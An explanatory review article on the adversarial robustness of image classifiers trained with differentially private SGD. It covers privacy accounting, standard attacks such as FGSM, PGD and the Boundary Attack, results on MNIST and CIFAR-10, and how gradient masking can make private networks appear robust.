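# Adversarial vulnerability of neural networks trained with differentially private SGD

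## Private training, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains neural networks in a way that limits what they can reveal about any one record in their training data. At each training step, it caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. A trained network is adversarially vulnerable if someone can change its answer by altering an input slightly in a carefully chosen way. Some applications need protection against both privacy leaks and these attacks. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) give medical image analysis and video surveillance as examples.

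Around 2020, researchers began testing whether private training makes networks easier to fool. Some of the studies that followed found that private networks could be fooled with smaller input changes than ordinary networks. Others found that apparent robustness was due to attacks failing for technical reasons, or found training settings that made private networks more robust. Many of the experiments use small image classifiers trained on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

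### Differential privacy

The privacy guarantee concerns the training procedure, not one finished network. Training involves chance, so the same dataset can lead to many different networks, some more probable than others. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

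Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Someone who inspects the trained network can therefore learn only a limited amount about whether a particular record was in the data. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller value means more privacy. At ε = 0, the dataset has no effect on the outcome, so the network learns nothing. Leaving δ aside, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as probable at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as probable at ε = 8. Analysts who release simple statistics usually keep ε below one, according to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), while deep learning practitioners commonly accept values up to about ten.

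The term δ allows for a small probability that the bound fails. The guide recommends a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records because, in the worst case, each record has probability δ of being fully exposed, so δn records leak on average. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, δ = 10⁻⁵ gives 0.6 expected exposures and δ = 10⁻⁶ gives 0.06. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not lead to this worst case, because a looser bound still holds when the bound at ε fails.

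Papers also disagree on what "differ in a single record" means. Some define it as adding or removing a record and others as replacing one, and a guarantee for replacement is roughly twice as strong at the same ε. Privacy budgets from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small batch of training examples, computes how the loss (the measure of error) would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted a private version of SGD to deep networks.

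1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N training records independently with probability q, so that the expected batch size is qN.
2. For each example i in the batch, compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Clip each gradient separately: replace gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖₂ / C). A gradient longer than the clipping norm C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
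4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the weights.

Suppose a network has two weights and a batch has two examples, with gradients (3, 4), of length 5, and (0.3, −0.4), of length 0.5. With C = 1, clipping divides (3, 4) by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8), and leaves (0.3, −0.4) unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.4), and DP-SGD then adds noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate. At σ = 1.3, a value that Tursynbek and colleagues used, this standard deviation is larger than either coordinate.

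Clipping also changed the direction of the step. The unclipped sum is (3.3, 3.6), which points about 24 degrees away from (0.9, 0.4) because the example with the long gradient dominates it. Abadi and colleagues warn that if C is too small, the average clipped gradient may point in a quite different direction from the true one. Increasing C, however, also increases the noise. As a practical choice, they suggest the median length of the unclipped gradients.

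In real networks, the noise is less overwhelming on each weight but more overwhelming in total. With a batch of 256 and σ = 1.3, dividing by the batch size reduces the noise on each weight to about 0.005. But in a network with a million weights, the noise vector before this division has a typical length of 1.3 × √1,000,000 = 1,300, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and largely cancels over many steps.

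### Which settings the privacy budget depends on

Each training step uses up some privacy, and an accounting method adds up the total loss, ε. The total depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling ratio q (and so the batch size, for a given dataset), the number of steps T, and the chosen δ. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range, noise proportional to q√(T log(1/δ)) / ε is enough, so ε grows roughly as q√T / σ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they calculated ε ≈ 1.26 after 100 passes through the data and ε ≈ 2.55 after 400, so training four times as long about doubled ε. An older accounting method gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same two runs. A reported ε is thus an upper bound, and part of any difference between two papers' values may come from the accounting method.

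The clipping norm C does not enter the privacy calculation as long as σ stays fixed. Doubling C doubles both the most that one record can contribute to the sum and the noise, and only their ratio matters for privacy. *Lap2* (2026), a paper on a variant of DP-SGD with Laplace noise, likewise describes DP-SGD as scaling the noise by C after the accounting. Some papers write σ for the whole standard deviation of the noise, and in that notation changing C while holding σ constant does affect the privacy guarantee.

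The learning rate does not affect the privacy guarantee either. Differential privacy has a property called post-processing, which means that no computation on a private result can weaken its guarantee unless the computation uses the data again. As *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains, the noisy gradient is already private when the algorithm applies it to the weights, so scaling it by the learning rate is post-processing.

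All this holds for a single training run. If a developer trains twenty networks on the private data to find the best C and learning rate, the simplest accounting adds up the privacy losses from all twenty.

The privacy budget ε therefore does not determine what kind of network training produces. Two networks can have the same ε even if one was trained with a tiny clipping norm and a high learning rate and the other with a large clipping norm and a low learning rate. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that DP-SGD's performance is highly sensitive to choices including the clipping threshold, noise multiplier, learning rate, batch size and activation function. There is no reason to expect robustness to be less sensitive than accuracy, so an experiment at one setting is weak evidence about private training in general.

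### Adversarial examples and attack radii

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that lead a model to a wrong answer. More exactly, let f be a classifier and x an input that f assigns to its correct class y. An input x′ is an adversarial example within attack radius γ if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and f(x′) ≠ y. (Many papers write ε for this radius. Here ε always means the privacy budget.)

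The meaning of the radius depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both norms. A network can withstand one kind of change better than the other, so a robustness figure should include both the norm and the radius.

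Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can affect a network's output so much. For a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by γ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by γmn. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions tend to cancel. In their MNIST experiments at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training the same type of network on images with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel left the error at 86.2%, but training it on adversarial images (adversarial training) reduced the error to 17.9%. Randomness during training is evidently not a defence in itself. This matters for DP-SGD, which adds its noise to the weight updates rather than to the images.

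### The attacks

Attacks are procedures that search for adversarial examples. Most follow the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, x′ = x + γ · sign(∇ₓL). It moves every pixel up or down by γ, whichever raises the loss. The method is quick, but it uses a linear approximation of the loss and misses adversarial examples that a search with more steps would find.

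Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, the algorithm moves back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

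Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to an input that makes a network choose the attacker's target class. Their ℓ2 attack minimises ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · h(x′), where x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, and h is positive as long as the network scores some other class above the target. They chose the constant c by binary search and minimised the expression with a gradient-based optimiser. They built the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded every time against networks trained this way.

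*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presents the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted label, not its gradients or confidence scores. The attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies. It then makes small random moves towards the original, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. Against an MNIST network, its median squared change per pixel was 0.0036, compared with 0.0022 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.042 for FGSM. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can therefore come close to one with full access to the network, but needs many more queries.

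Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common reasons why PGD overstates robustness. Researchers fix the step size in advance, and they use a loss (cross-entropy) whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2γ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. They also devised a loss that depends only on ratios between differences of the network's raw scores, so overall confidence does not affect it. The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Averaged over their test models, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy,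 and 48.53% under APGD with the new loss.

AutoAttack combines APGD under both losses with two older attacks: FAB, which searches for a minimal change, and Square Attack, which makes random changes guided by the model's output scores. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it found robust accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

| Attack | Information it uses | What it looks for |
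|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Input gradient, once | An error within radius γ |
| PGD, APGD | Input gradient at every step | An error within radius γ |
| Carlini–Wagner | Input gradient at every step | The smallest successful change |
| FAB | Input gradient at every step | The smallest successful change |
| Square Attack | Class scores | An error within radius γ |
| Boundary Attack | Predicted label | The smallest successful change |

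Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without any attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within γ. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. The bound is loose if the attack is weak or is hindered by gradient masking, in which input gradients are of little use although adversarial examples lie close by. The distinction between attacks that use gradients and attacks that do not therefore matters a good deal for private networks. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) classes Carlini and Wagner's attack as "optimization-based" and PGD as gradient-based, but both depend on input gradients, so agreement between them is not a check against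 masking.

### Weight gradients and input gradients

DP-SGD and the attacks both use gradients of the same loss, but with respect to different variables. During training, DP-SGD clips the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, and adds noise to it. After training, an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which DP-SGD does not clip.

In a linear model with score z = w·x and loss ℓ(z), the weight gradient is ℓ′(z)·x and the input gradient, which an attacker uses, is ℓ′(z)·w. DP-SGD clips the weight gradient to a length of at most C before updating the weights. The input gradient contains w, the sum of all the updates so far, whose length DP-SGD does not limit. Private training still affects w indirectly, and the effect on robustness could go either way. Clipping may keep the weights small, which would weaken an attack, but accumulated noise may enlarge them in directions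 unrelated to the task.

The guarantees differ in the same way. Privacy means that the training procedure is stable when one training record changes, while robustness means that a finished classifier is stable when one test input changes. Neither implies the other. An untrained network with random weights is perfectly private, with ε = 0, but may still change its answer when the input changes slightly. A program that stores its whole training set and gives each new image the label of the nearest stored one can be quite robust if the classes lie far apart, but anyone who opens the file can read the training records.

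General arguments have done little to settle whether private training should help or hurt robustness. Tursynbek and colleagues reasoned that making individual records less conspicuous could either widen or narrow the region around a sample in which the prediction stays the same. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect harm. Clipping and noise slow training, and a network that has not converged tends to have large gradients at test points, which makes adversarial examples easier to find there. If that is right, the damage comes from incomplete training, and better tuning might undo some of it.

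One line of work applies the mathematics of differential privacy directly to robustness. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presents PixelDP, which adds noise to an image or to an early layer of the network so that the average prediction provably changes little when a few pixels change. PixelDP treats the pixels of one test image as the records to protect, and the paper states that its training algorithm provides no differential privacy for the training data.

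### Comparing networks of unequal accuracy

Private networks usually make more mistakes than non-private ones even on unperturbed inputs. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy without privacy and 97%, 95% and 90% at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they reached 80% without privacy and 73%, 70% and 67% at ε = 8, 4 and 2. If a private network also has lower accuracy under attack, some of the difference was already present on unperturbed inputs.

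The simplest remedy is to compare the accuracy gap under attack with the gap on clean inputs. The MNIST networks of Tursynbek and colleagues had clean accuracies of 99.14% and 96.53%, so only a gap wider than 2.6 percentage points under attack counts as a sign of extra vulnerability. This comparison can also mislead. If an attack halved the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks with 80% and 67% clean accuracy, they would end at 40% and 33.5%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to 6.5 even though each network lost the same proportion of its correct answers. At large radii, the accuracy of every undefended network falls towards zero, so the gap must close regardless of how the networks differ.

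Boenisch and colleagues instead attacked only images that the network under test already classified correctly, using 1,000 for each experiment. This keeps existing errors from counting as successful attacks, which matters especially for attacks that measure distance. Carlini and Wagner point out that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases, and those zeros lower the average distance. But networks may then be tested on different images. A private network that misclassifies untidy digits is tested only on the tidy ones, which could make it look more robust than it is.

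One could also compare networks with equal clean accuracy, for example by stopping the ordinary network's training early. That answers a narrower question, since nobody would deploy the weakened network. The gap in clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data and computation. *How to DP-fy ML* notes that with enough of both, a private network can often come close to an ordinary one. Experiments on datasets as small as MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore measure the combined effect of privacy and limited data.

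## Gradient attacks on private and non-private digit classifiers

In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of private and ordinary networks under attack. They trained a LeNet, an early type of convolutional network, on MNIST with and without differential privacy. The network had convolutional layers of 20 and 50 channels followed by fully connected layers of 500 units. Both versions trained for 50 epochs in batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.05. The private version used σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gave a privacy budget below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. It scored 2.6 points lower than the ordinary network on clean images.

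### Accuracy under FGSM and PGD

Under FGSM, the single-step attack, the private network's accuracy fell faster than the non-private network's as the ℓ∞ radius grew. The gap reached 15.4 points at γ = 0.12 and exceeded 2.6 points at every radius plotted.

The table gives the accuracies after 40 steps of PGD. The last two columns give these accuracies divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of each network's correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

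| Radius γ | Ordinary | Private | Gap (points) | Share surviving, ordinary | Share surviving, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.14% | 96.53% | 2.61 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% | 19.55 | 81% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% | 5.79 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% | 0.77 | 1% | 0.2% |

At γ = 0.1, the attack made the ordinary network misclassify 19% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 37% for the private network. The private network's lower clean accuracy therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The choice of test images can't explain it either, because MNIST has 10,000 of them, which makes the standard error of each accuracy at most half a percentage point.

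Only intermediate radii can reveal a difference in robustness between two networks like these, because the attack changes almost nothing near radius zero and succeeds on nearly every image at a large radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with γ = 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can do well at that radius, since it must give the same answer for every image. At γ = 0.3, both networks were wrong on at least 99% of images, so the narrow gap between them does not show that the private network was as robust as the non-private one.

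The number of attack steps also matters more at larger radii. At γ = 0.1, going from 30 steps to 40 lowered each accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so the attack had nearly converged. At γ = 0.2, the same increase lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 15.84% to 10.15% and the private network's from 7.88% to 4.36%. A longer attack would probably have lowered both further.

Tursynbek and colleagues also counted the PGD steps needed to produce a wrong answer, at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and with several step sizes. The attack needed fewer steps against the private network. The step count still distinguishes the networks at γ = 0.3, where accuracy no longer does, but it measures how quickly an attack succeeds, not how close the nearest adversarial example is.

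### Corrupted digits and CIFAR-10

The same two networks were also tested on MNIST-C, a version of the test set with 31 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog, rotation and random noise. Average accuracy was 90.72% for the ordinary network and 74.73% for the private one. A few corruptions account for much of that difference. When the brightness changed, the ordinary network scored 96.71% and the private one 27.62%, and fog and frost produced gaps of more than 60 points. With shot noise and speckle noise, both random changes to pixels, the gap was below 3 points. The median gap over the 31 corruptions was 6.7 points, less than half the average gap.

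Both networks received the same corrupted images, and the corruptions were not computed from any network's gradients. Misleading gradients therefore cannot have caused the difference, so the private network was more fragile in at least one way that does not depend on the quality of an attack. This fragility is different from adversarial vulnerability, because fog can change every pixel by a large amount, while an attacker looks for the most damaging small change. Tursynbek and colleagues note that even adversarially trained networks do much worse on MNIST-C.

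They reported accuracy under attack only for MNIST, not for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they pre-trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and then trained only the fully connected layers, using σ = 1 and C = 3 for the private version. Clean accuracy was 81.3% without privacy and 70.1% with it. They considered an attack comparison uninformative given this 11.2-point gap, so they measured the distance and curvature of the decision boundaries instead. Reporting the share of correctly classified images that remained correct under attack would have partly accounted for the gap.

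### A replication on two architectures

In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues repeated the PGD comparison on MNIST with two architectures and more private settings, with σ between 0 and 3 and C between 1 and 10. They kept the learning rate of 0.05 and the 50 epochs, with batches of 250. Their first network, also called LeNet, was smaller than the earlier one, with 6 and 16 channels in its convolutional layers. The second was a custom design with 16 and 32 channels and larger filters (8 by 8 pixels in the first layer). They ran 40 steps of PGD at radii from 0 to 0.5 and recorded the success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack made the network misclassify.

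On LeNet, PGD succeeded more often against every private version than against the ordinary one, in line with the 2020 results. On the custom network, however, private versions with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 or 3 were about as robust as the ordinary version or more robust, while larger clipping norms made the attack easier.

Tursynbek and colleagues also used σ = 1.3 and C = 1. With almost equal batch sizes and the same number of passes, the three private networks with these settings have nearly the same privacy budget. Yet PGD was more successful against the private version than against the non-private one for both LeNets, but not for the custom network. Whether private training appears to hurt robustness therefore depends on the architecture as well as the privacy settings.

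### Attacks that stop improving

Both groups also found private networks on which the attacks stopped improving. In the 2020 experiments with C = 3, accuracy under FGSM fell and then levelled off as the radius grew. With still larger clipping norms, it levelled off higher. Boenisch and colleagues saw a similar plateau with PGD on their custom network at C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, where the success rate stopped rising before it reached 100%. At γ = 0.3, the success rate against these networks was flat after about ten steps, while the attack eventually succeeded on every image for the other networks. Their LeNet showed no plateau, and at C = 10 more noise made it easier to attack.

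A plateau could mean that some images have no adversarial example even at a large radius, or that the attack fails to find the ones that exist. Tursynbek and colleagues took it as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict, while Boenisch and colleagues suspected gradient masking. FGSM and PGD cannot show which explanation is right because both follow the input gradient.

The other FGSM and PGD results also depend on gradients, so they may misstate the gap in robustness between private and ordinary networks. If a private network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, its measured robustness is too high and the true gap is wider than the measured one. But an ordinary network with 99% accuracy on MNIST may be so confident in its predictions that the gradient of PGD's usual loss vanishes, and part of its apparent advantage could then come from the attack failing.

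Neither group reported how much its results varied over repeated training runs. A gap of nearly 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences on the custom network might be. Both groups also trained their private and ordinary networks at the same learning rate, although the best rate for one may not suit the other. Three small architectures tested on one dataset of handwritten digits are a narrow basis for a claim about private training in general.

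### Later comparisons on other data

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, used PGD to attack networks trained on several datasets. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), they used settings that other researchers had chosen for high clean accuracy. The private networks had C = 0.1 and a learning rate ten times that of the ordinary ones. They also fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of faces, using DP-RMSprop, which clips gradients and adds noise as DP-SGD does but adapts the step size for each weight. The table shows robust accuracy after 20 steps of PGD.

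| Data and attack radius | Ordinary | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 16/255 | 82.06% | 77.67% | 80.28% | 85.82% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.0 | 66.58% | 63.95% | 73.32% | 77.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.24% | 54.62% | 57.87% | 60.52% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2, 0.5 | 25.21% | 46.09% | 54.30% | 59.23% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18, ℓ2, 0.25 | 66.89% | 47.02% | 56.92% | 57.40% |

On MNIST, the private network with a privacy budget of ε = 2 was slightly less robust than the ordinary one, while the network with ε = 8 was more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, all three private networks were more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, even though their clean accuracy was three to four points lower. A stronger attack increased their lead. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, PGD overestimated the ordinary network's robustness more than that of the private network with ε = 2. Replacing PGD with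 APGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 64.44% to 53.41%, but the private network's only from 69.71% to 67.13%.

On CelebA, by contrast, the ordinary ResNet-18 was more robust to the ℓ2 attack than the private ones. It kept 73% of its correct answers under attack, while the private networks kept 59% to 67%. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 91.91% compared with 80.10% to 88.48%. Bu and Zhang describe their private CelebA networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones, if not more so. That fits their ℓ∞ results at 2/255, but every ResNet-18 scored about 1% on that test, too low for a useful comparison.

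Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022, *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia, at ε = 1.7, 3.4 and 7.0. Most of their attacks were transfer attacks at a radius of 8/255, in which they made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another with the same architecture. The robust accuracy of private networks was generally within two points of that of ordinary networks.

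However, the outcome depended heavily on which network was used to make the adversarial examples. In some cases, examples made on a private network fooled other private networks almost every time. When the examples were made on an ordinary network, the private networks attacked with them still had 30% accuracy, compared with only 5% for ordinary networks. Usynin and colleagues attribute the private networks' weaker results mainly to their lower accuracy on clean images, so the experiments do not isolate an effect of privacy on robustness.

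Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, added private training to adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell on all three datasets, from 94.59% to 73.15% on MNIST, from 76.71% to 46.99% on Fashion-MNIST and from 33.69% to 24.37% on CIFAR-10. The share of correct answers that survived attack also fell on the first two, from 95% to 77% and from 89% to 65%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 51% to 57%, because clean accuracy dropped more steeply than robust accuracy, from 65.97% to 43.08%. The paper reports no attack results for networks with private training alone, so its figures show the loss of accuracy from combining the two methods but do not directly test the original finding.

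Recent work has added little direct evidence. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, attacked networks trained privately at ε = 3, using PGD with a radius of 4/255. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10, but the paper gives no figures for non-private networks, so it is unclear how much of the CIFAR-10 drop is due to privacy. In its review of earlier work, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on the papers by Tursynbek, Boenisch, and Bu and Zhang for the effect of private training on robustness.

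Better tools for a larger replication now exist. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a Python library that includes DP-SGD, PGD, and five image and tabular datasets. Researchers can use it to measure how a defence against one risk affects a network's exposure to others. Waheed and colleagues note that the factors behind such side effects have not yet been comprehensively evaluated.

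## Apparent robustness from masked gradients, and the attacks that exposed it

PGD's success rate plateaued on some private networks, but PGD alone could not show whether those networks were actually robust. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues checked this with a gradient-free attack and transfer attacks, and also measured gradients inside the networks.

### Gradient masking

When a network's gradients are masked, the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, may lie very close to an image even though the input gradient at that image is zero or points in an unhelpful direction. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, making the network appear robust.

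Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. They described three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. They arise from operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors.
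- **Stochastic gradients** change from one evaluation to the next, because the classifier randomises its input or its own computation at test time.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use. They often occur in defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run, which amounts to a very deep network.

DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same input, and its gradients are not stochastic. Numerical errors and vanishing or exploding gradients can still mask its vulnerability. Any masking in a private network is an accident of training, so a researcher who is not testing a defence may not think to look for it.

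### Seven warning signs

Boenisch and colleagues used seven criteria for healthy gradients, drawn from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. A network that violates any of these criteria may have masked gradients.

1. Attacks with many steps succeed more often than one-step attacks.
2. Attacks with full access to the network succeed more often than attacks without it.
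3. Attacks that use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do not.
4. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds on every image.
5. More attack steps raise the success rate.
6. A larger attack radius raises the success rate.
7. Direct attacks succeed more often than adversarial examples made on a similar network.

Several of these criteria follow from simple logic. An attacker with full access to a network can always run an attack that does not need that access. If such an attack does better than the one that uses full access, the full-access method is poor. Similarly, a larger radius permits every change that a smaller one permits.

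The criterion about attack steps is weaker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to add steps until doubling their number no longer helps, so even a sound attack should eventually plateau. A plateau proves that the attack is failing only if its success rate levels off below 100% at a radius where every image must have an adversarial example. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 1 is certainly large enough, because the attacker can then replace the image with any other.

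A network can also satisfy every criterion and still have masked gradients. The guide describes its checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised the trend of treating a check for five signs of masked gradients as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise to a network.

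The signs of gradient masking are still useful for catching mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) discusses Sabre, a defence whose published evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. That result should have raised suspicion because the stronger attack did less damage. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

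### How large outputs can hide a gradient

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows one way masking can arise. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose only two classes matter for an image, and the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's. The probability of the wrong class is then 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007.

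For two classes, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = p_wrong · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_correct),

where p_wrong is the probability of the wrong class and the z values are the scores. At 0.007, p_wrong makes the gradient small, but that does not hinder FGSM or the usual ℓ∞ version of PGD. Both use only the sign of each component.

Multiplying all the network's scores by 22 leaves the highest score highest for every possible image, so no prediction changes and the decision boundary stays where it was. But the correct class now leads by 110, and p_wrong falls to about 10⁻⁴⁸. Neural network software usually works in single precision, which cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds p_wrong to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero.

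When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged, however large the radius. PGD stays at its starting point, which is either the original image or a random point near it. If this happens to a fixed share of the test images, accuracy under attack will fall at first and then level off as the radius grows, and adding more PGD steps will not lower it further. The curves from some private networks had this shape.

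Carlini and Wagner found this problem in networks trained with defensive distillation. The absolute values of the scores for one image added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network, and most gradients were so small that they became zero in single precision. Dividing the scores by 100 would let an older attack work again, but the same correction did not work for FGSM, for reasons Carlini and Wagner could not explain. Croce and Hein found that nearly all components of the input gradient were zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

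There is some reason to expect large scores from private networks too. In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020) observed that activations, the outputs of a network's internal units, explode as DP-SGD training progresses. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero but does not limit positive ones. Their MNIST network had convolutional and fully connected layers of the same sizes as those in Boenisch and colleagues' custom network. Replacing ReLU with a bounded function raised its accuracy from 96.6% to 98.1% at ε = 2.93. Boenisch and colleagues suggested testing whether this replacement would also improve robustness.

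Training noise alone can make weights large at the settings Boenisch and colleagues used. With a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 250, σ = 2 and C = 10, each step adds noise with standard deviation 0.05 × 2 × 10 / 250 = 0.004 to every weight. If nothing counteracts it, the noise accumulates over 50 epochs, or 12,000 steps, to a standard deviation of 0.004 × √12,000, or about 0.44. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the same estimate gives only 0.03. The effects of large weights multiply across layers and can produce very large scores. The estimate is rough because it ignores the training signal, which may counteract some of the noise.

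### Results of the Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels, so vanishing gradients cannot affect it. Boenisch and colleagues ran it for 25,000 steps on each network and saw no improvement from running it longer. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which the attack found an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 1 or 2.

| Clipping norm C | Noise multiplier σ | LeNet, within 1 | LeNet, within 2 | Custom, within 1 | Custom, within 2 |
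|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | None | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 36.3% | 76.7% | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 41.3% | 81.3% | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 49.7% | 82.1% | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

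The custom networks with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3 were the easiest to fool, even though they had looked unusually resistant to PGD, whose success rate stalled below 100%. Within a distance of 1, the Boundary Attack fooled the network with σ = 2 on 98.3% of images and the one with σ = 3 on 93.6%, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. Within a distance of 2, it succeeded on every image for both private networks.

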